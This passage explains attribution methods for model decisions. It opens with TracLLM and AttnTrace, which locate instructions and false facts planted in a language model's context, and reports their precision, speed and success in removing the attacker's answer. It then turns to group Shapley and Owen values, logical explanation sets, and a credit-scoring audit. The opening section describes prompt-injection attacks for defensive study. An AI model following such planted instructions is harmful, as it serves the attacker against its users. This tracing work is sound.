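Precision rises mainly because there are more planted passages to fill the five places. Recall for instructions falls partly because the planted passages sometimes outnumbered those places, since some instructions ran across two passages and both counted as planted. With ten planted instructions, the researchers removed the five highest-ranked passages, checked whether the answer had changed, and ran the method again if it hadn't. This took 2.1 rounds on average and found 80 percent of the planted passages. The attacker's answer appeared in 79 percent of cases before the removals and 1 percent afterwards.

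*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights instead. Copies are a problem here too, because each attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the text. If a head scores $m$ pieces of text identically, none can receive more than $1/m$ of its attention. The researchers confirmed that the highest weight on any planted passage fell as they planted more passages.

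AttnTrace therefore scores random selections of 40 percent of the passages and averages over 30 selections. When five of 50 passages are copies, a selection that includes a given copy contains about 2.6 copies on average, so attention is split among fewer copies. Within each passage, the method counts only the five tokens with the most attention, since the rest are mostly noise.

| Five planted passages | TracLLM precision | AttnTrace precision | TracLLM time | AttnTrace time |
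|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.94–0.98 | 0.96–0.99 | 359–645 s | 19–44 s |
| False facts | 0.78–0.89 | 0.89–0.96 | 96–144 s | 6–9 s |

AttnTrace also reports five passages by default, so its recall falls as the number of planted passages rises. For models whose attention weights are not public, it uses the weights of a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, reading the same text and answer. These weights can't show what the original model attended to, but they can help an investigator find the planted text. In tests with three planted instructions, removing the passages that AttnTrace found reduced GPT-5's rate of giving the attacker's answer from 60 percent to zero.

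Both evaluations count a passage as correct if the researchers planted it. That is the right standard for cleaning up a document, but it doesn't establish which of the five copies the model used for a particular answer. A passage's absence from a method's list also doesn't show that the model did not rely on it. If a method reports only five passages and there are ten copies, it leaves out at least five of them.

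Removing the reported passages and checking the answer gives firmer evidence. If the harmful answer disappears, the remaining text was not enough to produce it. If it stays, the remaining text may contain more copies, or the model may have given that answer without any of them. In one of TracLLM's tests, the wrong answer appeared in 68 percent of cases with three planted passages, 19 percent after removal and 17 percent with none planted.

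A passage that remains after a successful removal may still have contributed to the answer if it worked only in combination with a removed passage. In tests where two planted passages jointly produced the answer, showing the model one passage at a time identified only 14 to 36 percent of the planted passages. TracLLM identified at least 91 percent and AttnTrace at least 98 percent.

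## Reporting on groups of inputs

If an investigator removes five planted passages at once and the harmful answer disappears, that is evidence about the five passages as a group. Auditors can get similar evidence from attribution scores by treating all copies of a piece of information as one unit. They then don't have to determine which copy the model used, but the group's score doesn't show which one it was.

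### Group Shapley values and the Owen value

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, divide the inputs into groups that don't overlap and apply Shapley's formula to the groups. All members of a group enter together. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and $G$ is their number, the score of group $A$ is

$$\phi_A = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G}\setminus\{A\}} \frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{A\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

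Here $T$ is a collection of other groups, $|T|$ counts groups rather than inputs, and $v(T)$ is the output when every input in those groups is known.

If district and income form one group, the refused applicant's group score is the effect of removing both, $f(1,1)-f(0,0)$, which is 1 for all five credit models. The score does not depend on $f(1,0)$ or $f(0,1)$, where the models differ.

Adding a third, independent input shows how group scores compare with single ones. Suppose a lender refuses applicants who have missed a payment and live in a high-default district, and its data marks high-default districts in two columns. The model might check only column 1, accept a mark in either column, or require marks in both. The scores below are for an applicant with a missed payment and both district marks, measured against a baseline of 0.

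| District columns the model requires | Shapley values (payment, column 1, column 2) | Sum for the columns | Group Shapley values (payment, columns) | Owen values (payment, column 1, column 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½, 0 |
| Either | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | ⅓ | ½, ½ | ½, ¼, ¼ |
| Both | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅔ | ½, ½ | ½, ¼, ¼ |

If either column is enough, the payment adds 1 in the four of six orders where it does not come first. Column 1 adds 1 only in the order payment, column 1, column 2. Adding up the single scores gives the district ⅓ in this case, and ½ or ⅔ if the model combines the two copies of the same fact differently. The group score is ½ in every case. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of separate functions of each group and the groups are independent. Here the first condition fails, because the payment matters only together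 with the district.

The Owen value scores single inputs but respects the groups. It averages an input's contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group stay next to each other. For input $i$ in a group $P$ of $p$ members, with $m$ groups in all,

$$\omega_i = \sum_{T}\sum_{K\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\frac{|K|!\,(p-|K|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T\cup K\cup\{i\}) - v(Q_T\cup K)\bigr],$$

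where $T$ runs over collections of the other groups and $Q_T$ holds all their inputs. In the example, four orders keep the two columns together. If either column is enough, column 1 adds 1 in one of the four, so its Owen value is ¼.

The Owen values of a group's members always sum to the group's Shapley value. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026) shows this for groups of two by adding the members' formulas, which cancels the terms with only one member present. But the Owen value doesn't distinguish "either" from "both", for the same reason that Shapley values don't distinguish OR from AND.

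The Owen value also violates symmetry, one of Shapley's axioms. In the last row of the table, all three inputs do the same job, yet the payment scores twice as much as each column. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the Owen value keeps the other standard properties but violates symmetry, because inputs in different groups have different sets of predecessors.

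Grouping also reduces computation: sorting 50 inputs into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that the result may lack detail or hide a single input that matters.

### Stability across models that agree on the data

In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) studied how much scores can change when a model changes slightly. Retraining makes this a practical concern at the lender Discover Financial Services, where the researchers worked. They call an explanation stable if two models with nearly the same outputs across the data get nearly the same scores.

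Marginal Shapley values can fail this test without limit. Suppose half the applicants are at (0,0) and half at (1,1), and compare $f = x_1$ with

$$f' = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2).$$

The two models give the same output for every applicant because the term in brackets is always zero. For an applicant at (1,1), the district's marginal score is ½ under $f$ and 5.5 under $f'$, while income's is 0 under $f$ and −5 under $f'$. The district and income scores add up to ½ under each model.

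Conditional scores are stable, but they don't show what distinguishes two such models. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent, marginal and conditional group scores are identical. An auditor can then calculate the group score by filling in absent groups at random, without estimating any conditional distributions, and the result is stable. The same holds for the sum of a group's Owen values, but not for each input's share of it. In the example, the Owen values under $f'$ are still 5.5 and −5.

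Independence is hard to satisfy, since people on low incomes may also miss more payments. If the groups are only weakly related, the agreement is approximate. In an audit of one deployed model, the instability of single-input scores is not always a defect, because the models $f$ and $f'$ would treat an applicant at (1,0) very differently and the group score does not show this difference.

### What Sum-of-Parts proves

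In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) give a different argument for groups. They study neural networks that calculate their output as a sum of contributions, so the scores are part of the calculation. To test how well such scores describe a function, they switch on a set of inputs, leave the rest at 0, and measure the gap between the change in the function and the sum of the scores in that set. The total insertion error is the sum of these gaps over all possible sets.

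If the two inputs of an AND have scores $a$ and $b$, the gaps between the summed scores and the output are $|a|$ for the first input alone, $|b|$ for the second alone and $|1-a-b|$ for both, so they total at least 1. If the pair can also have its own score, giving the pair 1 and each input 0 reduces the total to zero.

You et al. prove a lower bound for sums of two products that share a third of their inputs, and find that the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs. They also prove that scores for at most $m$ groups can exactly describe any polynomial with $m$ terms. They call inputs "correlated" when a function multiplies them together, so the theorem is about how a function combines its inputs, not whether the inputs agree in the data.

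The total error grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the number of sets grows even faster, so the average error per set falls. With 12 inputs, giving every input a score of zero produces a total error of 32 over 4,096 sets, an average below 0.01. The errors still matter because they fall on sets that contain most of the inputs, including the complete input, where scores of zero would miss the entire output.

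The theorem also doesn't justify merging copies into a single unit. The OR of two inputs is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, so an exact description needs three overlapping groups: each input alone with a score of 1, and the pair with a score of −1. A single score of 1 for the pair has a total error of 2, because it gives 0 instead of 1 when either input is present alone. The lowest total error possible with a single score is 1.

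The system that You et al. built learns its groups during training. It runs an existing model on each group separately and adds up the weighted results. This produces a new model, so the system's scores would not describe the model a lender has deployed.

### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping inputs by meaning or by statistical dependence, and say there is no gold standard for choosing the groups. For house prices, a group based on meaning might be "locality", which includes the distances to shops, public transport and a gym. Grouping by dependence combines inputs that vary together in the data. Miroshnikov and colleagues group inputs this way using a measure based on mutual information, which can detect relationships that ordinary correlation misses, such as the one between district code and minority membership in the three-district town.

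An auditor could also group inputs by how the model behaves, putting two together if either can replace the other. This would catch functional redundancy, as between the two smoke detectors, but miss an exact copy that the model never reads. Grouping by behaviour suits a claim about what the model would have done without an input. For a claim about whether some information reached the model, grouping by dependence is more suitable.

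Leaving a copy out of its group can distort the group's score. Suppose the lender stores the district in a third column, the model needs only one of the three, and the auditor groups only two. The group's score falls from ½ to ⅙, the third column gets ⅙, and the missed payment's score rises to ⅔. Removing the group no longer changes the decision, because the model can still use the third column. Software that searches for copies, such as Yuan and colleagues' detector, can miss some.

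A lender can manipulate a report through its choice of groups, even if the groups are complete and the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a refused applicant's district adds 0.4 to the risk score, an unpaid debt adds 0.3 and a short credit history adds 0.3. The district ranks first. If the lender reports debt and history together as "credit record", that group scores 0.6 and the district drops to second place. If owning a home lowers the risk score by 0.4, the lender could instead combine it with the district under "housing" and report a score of zero for that group.

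Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game. An auditor can limit how much the groups can be tuned by writing them down, with the reason for each, before calculating any scores. It also helps to publish results for other reasonable groupings and to list positive and negative contributions separately within each group.

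### Minimal sufficient sets and minimal change sets

An auditor can list the groups of inputs that determine the decision instead of giving each group a number. Formal explanation, which uses logic to prove statements about a model, uses two kinds of set. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines them for a model $\kappa$ that assigns the class $c$ to an applicant with values $v$.

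- A set $\alpha$ is sufficient if the class is always $c$ as long as the inputs in $\alpha$ keep their values, whatever the others are: $\kappa(x) = c$ for every $x$ with $x_i = v_i$ for all $i \in \alpha$.
- A set $\beta$ is a change set if the class can differ from $c$ when only the inputs in $\beta$ change: $\kappa(x) \ne c$ for some $x$ with $x_i = v_i$ for all $i \notin \beta$.

A set of either kind is minimal if no smaller set inside it also qualifies. This kind of sufficiency is stricter than the earlier baseline test because it has to hold for all values of the other inputs. For the refused applicant at (1,1), the minimal sets are small.

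| Model | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | {district} | {district} |
| $f = x_2$ | {income} | {income} |
| OR | {district} and {income} | {district, income} |
| AND or mean | {district, income} | {district} and {income} |

The mean appears with AND because the lender refuses only a score of 1.

Each list determines the other. A sufficient set must share at least one input with every change set. Otherwise, altering the change set could change the decision while the sufficient set stayed fixed. Conversely, any set that shares an input with every change set is sufficient, because changing the remaining inputs cannot alter the decision. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that share an input with every change set, and the minimal change sets are the minimal sets that share an input with every sufficient set. An input that appears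 in one list also appears in the other.

These lists also work for the two-of-three rule, which tests of single marks miss. For an applicant with all three warning marks, each list consists of the three possible pairs of marks.

The lists can be very long. If a lender requires ten of 20 marks and an applicant has all 20, there are 184,756 minimal sufficient sets. When the redundant inputs are copies, one of the lists can be much shorter. Suppose an answer needs five facts and a document states each fact in four places. There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ minimal sufficient sets, each containing one copy of every fact. There are only five minimal change sets, each containing all the copies of one fact, so an auditor would do better to report those.

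Finding even one sufficient set can be slow. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) note in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that checking whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every model. *Additive Models Explained* proves that checking is hard even for a sum of separate curves, if the inputs are continuous and the curves come from neural networks or boosted trees. Checking such a sum becomes fast when each input has only a short, fixed list of possible values.

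Change sets are usually easier to find than sufficient sets. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that finding a sufficient set takes more calls to a logic solver. Deriving the smallest sufficient set from the change sets is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice, often faster than searching for sufficient sets directly.

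If the analyst allows only realistic inputs, an input that the model never reads can count as sufficient. Cooper and Amgoud give an example in which a constraint between two inputs causes this. Exact copies cause it too, because if every applicant is at (0,0) or (1,1), the minimal sufficient sets are {district} and {income} for all five credit models. Cooper and Amgoud propose discarding a set if another explains strictly more cases. This removes the unread input in their example, where the constraint runs only one way, but two exact copies explain the same cases, so the rule keeps both.

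Change sets also need careful wording when inputs have many values. If {income} is a change set, some other value for income would reverse the refusal, but a small rise might not. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose an explanation that lists the new values and the other entries that must stay the same, and guarantees the new decision if both hold. A refused applicant could act on this explanation more safely than on the change set alone.

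### Scores that ignore duplication

An analyst who wants to keep one score per input can stop copies from reducing each other's scores. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) shows why this matters in biology. In its example, an outcome occurs when $f_1$ is present along with at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$. The Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After three copies of $f_1$ are added, each copy scores 0.15, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18 and rank first. A scientist who measures many proteins related to one suspected biological mechanism would make all of those proteins look unimportant.

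Their score, MCI, is an input's largest contribution to any set:

$$\text{MCI}(i) = \max_{S}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $v(S)$ measures predictive value, as in MinShap, so MCI describes the data. MinShap gives exact copies zero credit, but MCI gives every copy full credit, and adding copies doesn't change any input's MCI score.

Catav and colleagues derive MCI from three axioms. An input must score at least what it adds when every other input is present, removing other inputs from the analysis can't raise its score, and the scores must be the smallest ones that meet these two conditions. The scores no longer add up to the total. No method of scoring single inputs can avoid this if it gives copies equal scores and leaves scores unchanged when an input is copied. For example, if one input accounts for a total of 1 and gains an exact copy, both must score 1, which adds up to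 2.

MCI also weakens Shapley's rule that scores add when value functions do. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, prove that this makes MCI incompatible with averaging individual scores into a population score. For example, suppose two inputs combine as OR in half of all cases and as AND in the other half. Each input can add 1 in every case, on its own under OR and when joined to the other input under AND, so its average individual score is 1. But the average value function is ½ for either input alone and 1 for both together, so each input adds at most ½, which is its population score.

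*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) extends the idea from exact copies to any input whose information the others already contain. Adding such an input should leave the other scores unchanged.

An auditor could apply the same maximum to a deployed model's outputs. In the credit example, with the baseline at (0,0), each input then scores 1 under both OR and AND, so the auditor can't tell from the score whether one input was enough. But if adding an input to a set never lowers the output, an MCI of zero means that the input didn't change the output in any combination. A Shapley value of zero means the same for such outputs, but Shapley values split credit among copies, so each copy's share may look negligible. To confirm that an input's MCI is zero, the auditor would have to test every combination, because testing a sample gives only a lower limit for MCI.

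### Reporting a range or declining to answer

An auditor who has only the lender's log can report that the group score for district and income is exactly 1. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the district's own baseline Shapley value can still be anything from 0 to 1. If a query at (1,0) returns 1, the value is between ½ and 1, and a second query at (0,1) determines it exactly.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences*, give rules for when to report a single value, a range or no answer. Their problem is only analogous to redundant inputs. They want to explain a hidden preference, such as a liking for jazz, and have several imperfect measurements of it, called proxies, such as purchases and profiles written by language models. Each proxy leads to its own attribution scores, which may partly reflect the measurement method.

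Suppose at most $r$ of $K$ measurements give a wrong score for an input. If $r$ is less than half of $K$ and the scores are on the same scale, their median is correct. If $r$ is half of $K$ or more, no method can always recover the true score, because two different true scores could have produced the same measurements.

When even the good measurements may be off by up to $\epsilon$, the method reports every value within $\epsilon$ of at least $K-r$ scores. Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.4, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

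| Wrong scores allowed | Possible true values | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The assumptions are false |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.3 | The effect is positive |
| 2 | −0.5 to −0.3, or 0.1 to 0.4 | No conclusion about the sign |

In tests with known answers and correct assumptions, the method gave a sign for 95 to 97 percent of the inputs that mattered, and none of the signs was wrong. On purchases by 1,000 Amazon customers, it gave no sign for 98.5 to 100 percent of the scores. Withholding a sign was appropriate there, but it also shows how little the method can determine from poor measurements. For rock music, one language model's profiles were so hard to calibrate that $\epsilon$ was 1.756, although true scores could only lie between −1 and 1.

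Zhang and colleagues stress that agreement between measurements doesn't show that most of them are right. Their two language models were given the same purchase history and could make the same mistake. Similarly, if twenty retrained credit models all rank the district first, they may all reflect the same quirk in the training data, and averaging them, as in DASH, would not remove it.

### An audit of a credit model with two near-copies

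Suppose an applicant lives in a high-default district, has a low income and has missed a payment. A lender refuses her a loan and writes that the missed payment was the main reason, because that input has the highest Shapley value. An auditor who can query the model wants to check the stated reason.

The auditor first looks for copies. Among 10,000 past applicants, the district and income marks differ for only 200. A classifier trained to predict either mark from all the remaining columns does little better than chance, so the auditor finds no sign of a third copy. The auditor puts district and income in one group, leaves the missed payment separate, and records this grouping before calculating any scores.

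Next, the auditor submits all eight combinations of the three marks and leaves the rest of her form unchanged. The lender refuses any application with a risk score of 0.5 or more.

| District, income | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| (1,0) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| (0,1) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| (1,1) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The auditor can check the queries against the 200 exceptions in the log. If applicants with only one of the two marks scored about 0.5 higher than similar applicants with neither, the model probably scores the auditor's invented cases the same way it scores real ones.

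With no marks as the baseline, the missed payment has a Shapley value of 0.3, and district and income have 0.25 each. The lender's ranking is therefore arithmetically correct, but district and income score 0.5 as a group, which puts them above the missed payment. Either one adds 0.5 on its own, and the other then adds nothing, so they act as alternatives in the model.

The decision itself has two minimal sufficient sets, {district} and {income}, and one minimal change set, {district, income}. The missed payment is in none of these sets. Without it she would still have scored 0.6, and with it alone she would have scored 0.4.

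The auditor could word the finding about her application like this:

> With the rest of the form unchanged, the high-default district and the low income were each enough for refusal. Changing only one would not have altered the decision, but changing both would have led to approval. The missed payment raised the risk score by 0.3 but was neither necessary nor enough for refusal.

A separate finding concerns the model, and it matters under the German ban on address data:

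> The score depends on the district field. For an applicant without a low income, a high-default district raises the score by 0.5 when all other inputs stay the same.

The report should also give the model version, the baseline, the value function, the groups and the method used to search for copies. The queries can't show whether the program read the district or the income first, but they do show that the letter is misleading, because the lender would refuse the applicant again if she cleared her missed payment and reapplied with the same address and income.
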